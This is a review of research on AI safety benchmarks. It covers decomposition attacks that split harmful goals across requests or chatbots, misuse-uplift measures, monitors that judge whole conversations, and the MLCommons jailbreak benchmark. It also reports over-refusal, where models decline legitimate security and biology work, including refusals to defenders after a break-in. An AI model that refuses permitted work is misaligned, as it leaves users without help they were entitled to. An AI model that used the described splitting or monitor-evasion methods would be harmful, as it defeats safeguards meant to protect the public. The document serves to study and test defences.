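*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, with other measures of refusal. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm results and resistance to three jailbreaks across 19 models. The correlation with refusal of openly harmful XSTest prompts was only 0.24 across 17 models. This lower figure is hard to interpret because every model refused between 83% and 100% of those prompts, so there was little variation to correlate with AgentHarm results.

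The 0.72 correlation is also uncertain. Resampling by developer gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, which could include zero under favourable assumptions about two models with missing results. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on a test of scientific knowledge, had the best safety score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks. But when Wang and colleagues measured refusals instead, the 0.72 fell only to 0.67, so incompetence doesn't explain most of the correlation.

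### Does refusing open requests predict refusing split ones?

If refusal consists of several tendencies, a high score on open requests is weak evidence about split requests because it may mostly reflect tendencies that matter little for split ones. Even if there is only one tendency, the score can be weak evidence when open requests are much easier. Suppose an open request has a difficulty of −4 and a split request has a difficulty of 1, both with a discrimination of 1.5. The two earlier models, with abilities of 2 and 0, would each have a better than 99% chance of passing the open request, but their chances of passing the split one would be 82% and 18%.

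In Fu and colleagues' results on short prompts, the models scored identically on explicit requests but very differently on split ones. That gap alone can't show whether refusing split requests depends on a separate tendency or is just harder.

To test whether a refusal score measures a single tendency, someone would have to correlate refusal of open requests with refusal of the same goals split across instructions, using many models. The open requests would have to be hard enough for the models' scores to differ. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn benchmarks, and the HELM Safety data contain no split versions of the HarmBench goals.

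Rough calculations from published scores suggest that models which refuse more open requests also tend to refuse more split ones. On Fu and colleagues' longest prompts, where explicit scores ranged from 55% to 100%, the rank correlation between the 15 models' explicit and split scores is about 0.94. Shared difficulty with long texts could account for some of that, but the same explicit scores have a correlation of about 0.70 with the split scores on short prompts. In Kothamasu and colleagues' test, the correlation between the seven agents' refusal rates on whole and split tasks is about 0.93.

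They come from very few models, though, and many of the explicit scores differ by only one or two requests. Correlations across so few models can be misleading. Two of Wang and colleagues' agent-safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

Even a reliable correlation would only help predict which of two models is safer, not how safe either is. Six of the models Fu and colleagues tested refused or failed to fulfil every explicit request in the longest prompts, but their scores on split requests ranged from 52% to 78%.

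A better test could present each goal as both an open request and a split one, then use Stewart and colleagues' method to estimate a separate ability for each form in every model. A correlation close to 1 between the two abilities would suggest that split requests are mainly harder versions of the same test, and a much lower correlation would point to a separate tendency. The split items would need harmless counterparts, as in Fu and colleagues' control. The test would also need dozens of models, many more than the 15 and seven for which paired results exist.

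## How can a test measure harm that no single request shows?

When Maya's brother takes each errand to a different chatbot, a tester who checked each answer separately would find nothing objectionable. A safety test for this kind of harm has to measure something other than whether a model refuses a request.

Some researchers measure how much an attacker gains from all the answers together, and others test whether a monitor can recognise a harmful series of requests when it sees the whole series. Both approaches find problems that refusal rates miss. In the best-developed test of attackers' gains, GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did but was about as vulnerable to split requests. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on what the attacker could have done without the model, and the monitors tested so far would flag many innocent people.

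### Harmless answers can add up

Most tests look for a forbidden output. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that these tests miss attackers who want information, because they can often work it out from answers that are each permitted.

Suppose Maya suspects there will be a party at one of four houses and wants to know which. Her relatives have agreed not to tell her. She asks her aunt, "Will you be home on Saturday?" and asks her cousin why the neighbours have borrowed twenty chairs. Both answer honestly without mentioning a party, and Maya becomes nearly sure it's at the neighbours' house.

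Glukhov and colleagues score what an attacker learns as

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after the exchange. If Maya goes from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. Multiplying by p_after stops tiny probabilities from counting for much. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

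A safeguard could limit how much each answer leaks, but an attacker can ask many questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no answer leaks more than ε, k answers can leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. In the simplest case, where that term is zero, ten answers that each leak up to 0.1 could together leak up to 1, so a test that passes each answer separately puts no useful limit on the total.

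They also derive a limit on usefulness. If a safeguard caps leakage, the most an honest user can learn depends on how much what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know. The baker delivering Maya's cake needs the address of the party, the same address Maya wants. If her relatives can't tell who is calling, any rule that keeps the address from Maya also keeps it from the baker.

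This shows that some conflict between safety and usefulness is unavoidable, but not how large it is in practice. To calculate the limit, someone would have to specify which knowledge is forbidden and what attackers already believe. The result for repeated questions also assumes a safeguard without access to the earlier ones, while a provider that keeps track of its users has more information.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to data privacy. People who released datasets used to assume that removing names protected everyone in them, until others identified individuals by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy, a later approach, limits how much any one person's data can affect what is released. The comparison fits the failure well but perhaps fits the remedy less well, because it's much easier to define one person's data than dangerous knowledge.

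They tested their measure on 744 multiple-choice questions that safety filters had flagged as unsafe. The questions came from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. When filters checked both the requests and the responses, attackers who split the questions still learned more than those who used a standard jailbreak. But Brown and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker using those models would have little reason to split them.

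### Which questions would an attacker need to split?

Brown and colleagues set out to write questions that an attacker would have to split. Their test is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), where a "stateful" defence is one that takes a user's earlier requests into account. They assume that the attacker has two models: a strong one with safeguards, and a weaker one without any. Every question must meet three conditions:

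- **Weak models can't answer it.** As in DecompBench, the attacker would otherwise have no need of the strong model.
- **Guarded models refuse it.** Otherwise the attacker could simply ask, and the test would say nothing about safeguards.
- **Strong models can answer it when they don't refuse.** Otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question was too hard or had no clear answer.

Brown and colleagues applied the conditions by running models on each candidate question. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates, using WMDP questions as a starting point. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them. Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions, plus 15 about cybersecurity, were also too hard for two weaker models, which had to get a question wrong in at least four of five attempts. (An appendix gives a larger starting total of 7,500 biology candidates, which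 would make the survival rate even lower.)

The last step removed about 95% of the questions that reached it. Lucky guesses can't explain this. If each question has four options, a model that only guessed would miss at least four out of five attempts on 63% of the questions. So the weak models could apparently answer most of the questions that the Claude models refused. Refusing those questions denies an attacker very little, if picking the right option is a fair guide to being able to do harm.

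The older harmful-prompt datasets have the same weakness. Brown and colleagues searched standard jailbreaking tasks for suitable items and found none that were both hard enough and refused. On HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the models they tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. A model's refusal rate on such requests may be a fair measure of its willingness to help, but it is a poor measure of how much the refusals protect anyone.

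BSD's answer key also has a weakness, because no expert checked that the answers were right. Brown and colleagues instead treat an answer as correct when three strong models agree on it, but those models may make the same mistakes.

### Results on fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues tested seven guarded models on the biology questions. In the decomposition attack, a small model without safeguards, Qwen2.5-7B, turned each question into separate requests and used the guarded model's replies to choose an answer. They compared this with four ordinary jailbreaks, and each method could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question. They scored each method by its misuse rate, the share of questions the attacker answered correctly.

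| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four ordinary jailbreaks | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The sample questions in the paper have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score far below that when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. An attacker who gets 45.3% with GPT-5's help scores only about 20 points higher than one who guesses.

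Decomposition beat the best ordinary jailbreak only on GPT-5. On the other six models, the best jailbreak was 2 to 15 points ahead, though choosing the best of four jailbreaks after seeing the results gives them a small advantage. Brown and colleagues say that decomposition works best, relative to other attacks, on the safest models. The GPT-5 result supports this, but an ordinary jailbreak did slightly better than decomposition on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also refused nearly all direct requests.

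The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably the most useful result for anyone who relies on refusal benchmarks. Both look very safe when asked directly. The best jailbreak succeeded 18.7% of the time on GPT-5 and 46.7% on Claude, so a test of ordinary jailbreaks would rank GPT-5 as much safer. That advantage did not carry over to decomposition, where GPT-5's misuse rate was 45.3% and Claude's was 41.6%.

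With only fifty questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The published margins are only two or three points, but they seem to reflect differences between repeated runs. GPT-5's 44-point rise is much too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table could easily change with another fifty questions.

Splitting by itself doesn't seem to have made these questions easier, though it may have made the agent tasks in DecompBench easier. When Brown and colleagues split WMDP questions that the guarded model would answer anyway, accuracy fell. When they had Qwen2.5-7B answer the parts itself instead of sending them to a guarded model, it scored 28% to 33%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from the guarded model's replies.

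Splitting had less effect on the cybersecurity questions. Models refused fewer of them to begin with, so there were fewer refusals for splitting to prevent. With only 15 questions, it's hard to conclude much more.

### What did the guarded model add?

A high misuse rate doesn't necessarily mean that the guarded model helped much, since the attacker might have done nearly as well without it. Misuse uplift takes this into account. Brown and colleagues define it as

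Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is the set of tasks, r_attack is the attacker's misuse rate with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the rate for the weak model alone.

They calculated the uplift for attackers with better models of their own. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the biology questions alone and 78% with help from GPT-5, an uplift of 10 points. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5, so the uplift was zero. Gemini 2.5 added more in both cases, raising Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20 points and Qwen3-235B's by 12.

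Attack success rate and uplift rank the two attackers in opposite orders. The attacker with Qwen2.5-72B got 78% of the questions right and the one with Qwen2.5-7B only 45.3%, but GPT-5 contributed about 10 points to the first score and 20 to the second. The success rate is more useful for judging how dangerous an attacker is, while uplift better measures how much GPT-5's safeguards are failing to prevent.

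The baseline can also be too low. Llama-3.1-405B scored 34% alone and 71% with GPT-5, an uplift of 37 points. But Llama refused some of the questions when asked directly, and an attacker could use a version with its safeguards removed. That version would presumably score more than 34% alone, so the true uplift is probably smaller.

These results also show that such a test can go out of date quickly. BSD's questions had to be too hard for weak models, as judged by Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, but other models that anyone can download already answered around 70% of them. One of the three models that settled the answer key was a Qwen3 model, which may have helped Qwen3-235B. Anyone using BSD today would need to replace the weak model with the best unguarded one available, and would probably need to replace many of the questions.

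Brown and colleagues argue that the test is still useful even if attackers have equally good models, because a company's service may be faster or have better tools. They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expert knowledge. Both claims are reasonable, but BSD doesn't test either one. A person might fail to combine the pieces where a model succeeds, or might know things that the model doesn't.

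### Spotting a plan across sessions

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could recognise an attacker from all of one user's requests. Their detectors had to distinguish parts of BSD questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

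A standard safety filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, had an AUC of 0.60 on single parts of split requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a detector assess them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained filter. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

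The harmless users in this test were unusual, since all their questions came from a dataset about dangerous knowledge. Ordinary users would probably be easier to tell apart from attackers. But the test assumes that the provider can link all the requests to one account, which isn't possible when Maya's brother uses three companies' chatbots.

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from 24 real cyberattack campaigns reported by companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 13 of these, someone directly observed the attackers using a language model. The evidence is less direct in another five, and in the remaining six it is unconfirmed that the attackers used one. The researchers reconstructed each campaign as well as they could from public information. A model then divided it into 4 to 16 requests, and a second researcher compared the result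 with the original report.

Each campaign has 100 variations, which makes 25,400 requests in total. Mehta and colleagues ran the requests in a sealed test environment and kept a set only if it achieved the campaign's goal. This check is a real strength of the benchmark, because it is easy to write harmless-looking requests that don't achieve a harmful goal when combined.

The paper reports that a judge that reads one prompt at a time performs near chance on these requests. The selection process guarantees this result, because the researchers released only requests that such a judge had already allowed. The result shows that the requests suit a test of user-level detection, but it does not measure how many split attacks a single-prompt judge would catch in real use.

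To test whether a detector can do better with the whole series, Mehta and colleagues needed harmless series for comparison. They first used single, unrelated sessions, but detectors easily told these from the attacks. They then made longer series about ordinary work, such as IT support, documentation and course preparation, and matched them to the attacks on features such as the number of sessions and the amount of text.

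Seven detectors worked from records of what the agent did, including links between sessions that used the same files or addresses. Their overall F1 scores were between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These scores are high, but the harmful and harmless records differ in more than their purpose. The harmful records come from agents that actually used the tools. To save money, Mehta and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the harmless ones, including the tools' output. A detector could therefore score well by learning to tell real records from made-up ones. The researchers say the two sets may differ in ways they didn't measure. Running the harmless tasks in the same environment would show whether the high scores depend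 on such differences.

The detectors also had an easier task than they would in practice. All 24 campaigns have test results from a single 70/30 split of the data, so the detectors had presumably trained on other variations of every campaign. These results don't show how well the detectors would do on a campaign they had never seen.

The results for individual campaigns are much more uneven. The best detector overall had an F1 of 0.81 on two of them and 0.06 on the one with the fewest requests. Its accuracy on that campaign was still 94.7%, because nearly all the test records were harmless. This implies it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless actions. That error rate matters because one person's work can involve dozens of actions, and the system scores a whole series by its most suspicious one.

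### Catching the harm in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores monitors on whether they flag misuse and when they first flag it. Timing matters because a monitor that flags a series of requests too late doesn't prevent the harm. A monitor that flags every opening request would prevent it, but would also block all legitimate use.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents working with users and tools. In some, a user splits a harmful task into several requests (the median is seven), and others contain harmless tasks of the same form. Another large group covers a different problem, malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. The monitor reads each transcript from the beginning, rates how suspicious it is from 1 to 10, and flags it if the rating reaches a chosen threshold.

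For every harmful transcript there is a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. If an agent agrees at message 12 to book the neighbours' garden for the secret party and sends the invitations at message 20, the monitor gets credit only if its first objection falls between those two messages. The tester looks for the threshold that maximises

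P(first objection is in the window | transcript is harmful),

subject to the condition that the monitor objects to no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

These are the results for split tasks with Gemma 4, a model from Google, as the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | Objected at any point | First objected in the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% |
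| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a model picks out from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The second monitor ranks best of the four in the first column but worst on timing, so the first column alone would mislead a tester. Nearly all the mistimed objections came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

Whether an early objection is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. The second monitor often objected to the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which would have prevented the harm. Pramod and colleagues found that allowing four extra messages before the window raised the timing scores they checked by 14 to 27 points. But other early objections came when there was little or nothing to object to. These look like foresight when the transcript is harmful, but a monitor with the same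 habit would raise false alarms on harmless transcripts.

In the first row of the table, a monitor that saw only one message at a time still flagged 78% of the harmful transcripts. Evidently, the agent's own messages often look harmful even if the requests look harmless. This is a reason to check what an agent does as well as what users ask. It also suggests that many of these tasks are less well hidden than the ones in *FragBench*.

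Pramod and colleagues included 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through. These are useful because they contain the same harmful requests but no completed harm. Most of the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These monitors were reacting partly to how the conversation sounded, as some models react to alarming words.

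The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 points on average. One Gemma model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. When two models marked where the harm began in 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, which is a problem for a measure that depends on exact positions.

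Allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts is also lenient. If one conversation in 1,000 is part of a harmful plan, a monitor that flags 96% of those and 10% of the rest would, out of a million conversations, flag 960 correctly and 99,900 wrongly. Fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

Lower false alarm rates are possible. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, and it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If such a monitor caught every harmful conversation in the same example, about 15% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. That might be accurate enough for deciding which accounts a person should review, but not for banning people automatically.

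### When refusing is the mistake

When a benchmark consists of harmless parts, a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better, because honest users ask for the same things.

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the separate requests in the BSD test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, so both declined more than half of the requests that were meant to look harmless. Perhaps many of these still sounded dangerous, so the models were right to be careful and the requests were poorly split. Or perhaps the requests were harmless, and the models would also refuse them from biology students. The refusals lowered the attacker's score in either case, so the misuse rate can't distinguish good judgement from excessive caution.

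One remedy is to subtract the refusals of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, asks whether a refusal rate is enough to describe a model's safety and also uses a measure called Youden's J. In its usual form, this would be

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

J is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. If the brother's request for a cake is word for word the same as a stranger's, a model that sees only that request must refuse both equally often, so J is also 0 however the company trains the model. A test made up of such requests therefore can't distinguish models with good judgement from those with poor judgement.

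People can disagree about whether a request should be answered. In the user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, 95 respondents first read that refusing might turn away normal users and that answering might help malicious ones. For a request from someone who wanted to know how scammers obtain personal information in order to protect their own, 56.9% of respondents leaned towards answering, 14.7% leaned towards refusing, and the rest were neutral or unsure. For a question about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% would answer, 34.7% would refuse, and 42.1% were neutral or unsure.

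With this much disagreement, a benchmark that marks every answer to such a request as a failure applies a standard that many users don't share. In the same survey, 66.3% of people said a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. This figure doesn't show how often such refusals happen, since someone who had met only one in several years of use would still answer yes. The survey was also small, and its requests came with innocent explanations that the parts of a split task may lack.

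Wrongful refusals are common in some professional work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security tasks built around 430 known software weaknesses. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. All five would score 100% if measured only on unsafe requests, but their J scores would range from 0.38 to 0.72.

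The paper also gives a case where this mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to respond, leading models refused to help with important defensive work, and the company switched to models it could run itself.

Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate the borderline requests by how much work would remain before someone could misuse a correct answer, rather than by how alarming the requests sounded. The scale had four levels, and the main analysis counts the lower two as safe. This comes closer to measuring what an answer contributes to an attack, which is what matters when the attack has many parts. But pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and they agreed on whether a request was safe or unsafe 82.4% of the time.

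Developers can make a safeguard stricter or looser, and the setting that looks best depends on the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of a safety filter. Stricter settings blocked more harmful prompts but also more legitimate ones. As the filter became looser, the share of XSTest's harmful prompts that got an answer rose substantially, while the share of AdvBench prompts that got an answer stayed low across a wide range of settings. A developer who used only AdvBench could therefore loosen the filter to block fewer legitimate prompts without noticing that more harmful prompts were also getting answers.

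Extra caution can also hurt users by making a model refuse harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts without added safeguards and 39% with an added instruction that encouraged refusal.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks and large differences between companies. It concludes that a benchmark can't prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals, because people disagree about how much useful research to give up for safety. A tester can still report how often a safeguard misses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and let readers decide which balance is acceptable. For split requests, the test should include harmless users who ask for the same things as the attacker, and count how many the safeguard would refuse.

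## What do current jailbreak benchmarks and developers' own tests cover?

A company choosing a chatbot is more likely to look at a published benchmark, or the safety results a developer releases with a new model, than to run any of the tests described so far. It therefore matters whether those benchmarks and results cover split requests.

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, released a jailbreak benchmark that compares how models respond to harmful requests before and after testers disguise them. It uses only single text prompts, so it doesn't cover harm spread over a conversation or several sessions. MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them splits a goal within one prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic also test conversations and agent tasks, but readers can't tell from a label such as "multi-turn" whether the user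 in the test ever states the goal.

### One request, plain and disguised

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, which they call seed prompts. Each model received the seeds as written and also in versions that the researchers had altered with known jailbreaks. The settings and the judge stayed the same, so any change in the share of unsafe responses should come from the jailbreaks. The main measure is the resilience gap:

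resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate under attack

Across the eight models, 11.08% of responses to plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) would be 18.65% whether the models had failed on 1% or 18% of the plain prompts, while the gap shows how much the attacks raised the failure rate.

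The way the researchers chose the plain prompts kept them from being too easy. They tried about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. In each of 11 hazard categories, they shortlisted the 75 prompts that drew safe responses from the most models, and two reviewers picked 24 of them. StrongREJECT did nearly the opposite, keeping only prompts that the leading models already refused.

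The reviewers preferred short, direct prompts with a clear harmful aim. These prompts are easy to disguise in many ways, but they often have no natural steps to divide, so Kothamasu and colleagues wrote new tasks for DecompBench.

Maple and colleagues chose the models by monthly downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size groups. They left out closed models, partly because a company that hosts its own model might retain the secret prompts or forbid such tests. The results therefore don't cover Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed GPT models. They also provide little evidence about products with added safety filters, which Maple and colleagues expect to be more resilient than bare models.

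### What the average gap hides

The average gap of 7.57 points across the eight models describes neither the smaller nor the larger models well. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points. Their gaps add up to about 63 points, while all eight add up to about 61, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

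This is weak evidence that larger models resist jailbreaks better. The groups divide at 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B, almost exactly at the boundary, counts as large. Moving it to the smaller group would cut that group's average to about 16 points or less.

The researchers also chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models, two of them small, and keeping those that worked best. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, is among the eight models in the benchmark and helped generate the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's gap may therefore be too high, though they calculate that removing that attack wouldn't change its grade.

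A negative gap has several possible explanations. The model may give a harmless reply because it doesn't understand the disguised request, or the judge may miss harmful content in an unusual format. The model may also refuse because it recognises the jailbreak's form. Maple and colleagues can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Chance could contribute too, since a rate of about 11% on 264 prompts has a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

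For split requests, it matters most whether models are reacting to the jailbreak's form. Suppose Maya's chatbot has learned to refuse any role-play. It would refuse her brother's party request if he presented it as a scene from a play, and it would get an excellent resilience gap. But it would also refuse to help Maya rehearse a real play, and it would still order the cake, because a request for a cake doesn't look like any known jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would reveal this habit, and Maple and colleagues say they may do so in future.

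The results also vary by hazard:

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
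| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

On plain requests, the models gave unsafe responses about 13 times as often for sexual content as for violent crime, but under attack the two rates were within one percentage point of each other. A test that used only plain requests would therefore have been most misleading about some of the most serious hazards. The exact gaps are uncertain because the 1.56% rate for violent crime represents only three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 prompts and eight models. A rate that low also has far more room to rise than to fall.

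Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories hardly worked, with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, at most about four points above the rate for plain prompts. Some of these four require the model to decode altered text, so a low rate may mean that the model couldn't read the request.

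The average gap was much larger in the first version of the benchmark, at 19.8 points for text prompts. MLCommons' announcement of that version reported that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on plain prompts. The smaller gap in the second version doesn't show that models have improved, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed. Readers also can't compare individual models across the two versions, because *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which gives the earlier results, doesn't name the models.

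### Does it include split requests?

Each test is one text prompt and one response, with no memory of earlier prompts. The benchmark therefore can't cover a goal spread over a conversation or a decomposition attack split across separate sessions. It also leaves out images and agents that use tools.

A compositional attack would fit the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, since all its parts are in one prompt. MLCommons sorts jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 finer mechanisms, but none of the categories that Maple and colleagues discuss in their results involves dividing a goal into parts. Their description of the attacker allows changes to a prompt's structure and order, which might include splitting. However, the benchmark covers only some of the 17 mechanisms, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, so a good resilience gap may not indicate how well a model handles split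 requests.

One model, GPT-OSS 120B, appears in both this benchmark and Fu and colleagues' test. Its gap here was only 3.3 points. In their test, its safety ratio was 9 points lower for split requests than for explicit ones on short prompts, and 58 points lower on the longest prompts. A reader could not have predicted the 58-point gap from the 3.3-point one, though the two aren't directly comparable, because the tests use different requests and judges and much of the 58 points is due to the length of the text.

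The paired design would suit split requests. Testers could give each model the same goal once openly and once in pieces, as Fu and colleagues did, and report the difference as a resilience gap. If the pieces were spread across separate sessions, testers would also need a new way to judge the responses, because the AILuminate standard assesses one response at a time and doesn't cover harm that builds up over repeated interactions.

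### How far can the judge be trusted?

The judge is a group of language models that rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" is how far the response presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much it would help someone carry it out. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. If a chatbot told Maya's brother that surprise parties are unkind and then gave him a complete timetable, the response would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it would be judged unsafe.

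To check the judge against human ratings, the researchers collected 859 responses from 12 models, using 15 seeds and ten attacks. Nine reviewers rated the first 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict (1 is perfect), but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. A single reviewer rated the other 819, so the 0.88 is based on less than 5% of the responses.

By these human ratings, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed harm, and this judge had the best balance of the two among those they tried. They chose it using the same 859 responses, which tends to make its error rates look lower than they would be on new responses. They also implemented a twelfth attack but left it out of the results because of a problem with how the judge handled it.

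The judge's 37.9% false-positive rate in the check can't hold for the benchmark's own responses. If it did, the judge would label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even for a model that gave only safe ones, yet the reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because the benchmark contains more outright refusals, which are easy to recognise. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

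Judge errors can distort the gap in either direction. If the judge catches a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, and both shares are the same for plain and disguised prompts, then

reported gap = (s − f) × true gap.

If the judge correctly flags 83.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flags, say, 10% of safe ones, a reported gap of 7.57 points between disguised and plain prompts would mean a true gap of about 10.3. But these rates probably differ between the two kinds of prompt, because Maple and colleagues found that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 13% of safe responses to disguised ones, it would report a gap of about 7 points even if the jailbreaks had no effect.

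For this reason, Maple and colleagues trust the grades more than the percentages. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, while the other grades compare a model with a reference model. A model with at most half the reference's unsafe rate is "Very Good", and one with at least three times that rate is "Poor". The comparison cancels some of the errors that affect all models alike, but not errors that depend on how a particular model writes. These relative grades also show only how safe a model is compared with the reference.

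### Should the attacks be secret?

MLCommons publishes the scoring rules and the judge's error rates but withholds the disguised prompts, the names of the attacks, the code and the models that make up the judge. It keeps full records for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks work. Maple and colleagues based each decision about what to publish on the worst realistic harm, reasoning that nobody can take back a published result. They also withhold each model's results by hazard until they can give margins of error, which seems wise because each hazard has only 24 prompts.

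They have two main reasons for secrecy: to avoid helping attackers, and to stop developers from training models to pass the test. The second is more persuasive. All the attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a determined attacker could probably find them, but not learn which settings worked best. But once a developer has the exact prompts, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them.

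The protection is incomplete because the seed prompts come from the public part of AILuminate. A developer could train a model to refuse them, which would improve the model's score on plain prompts and might widen its resilience gap even though the model was no easier to jailbreak. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from its private set.

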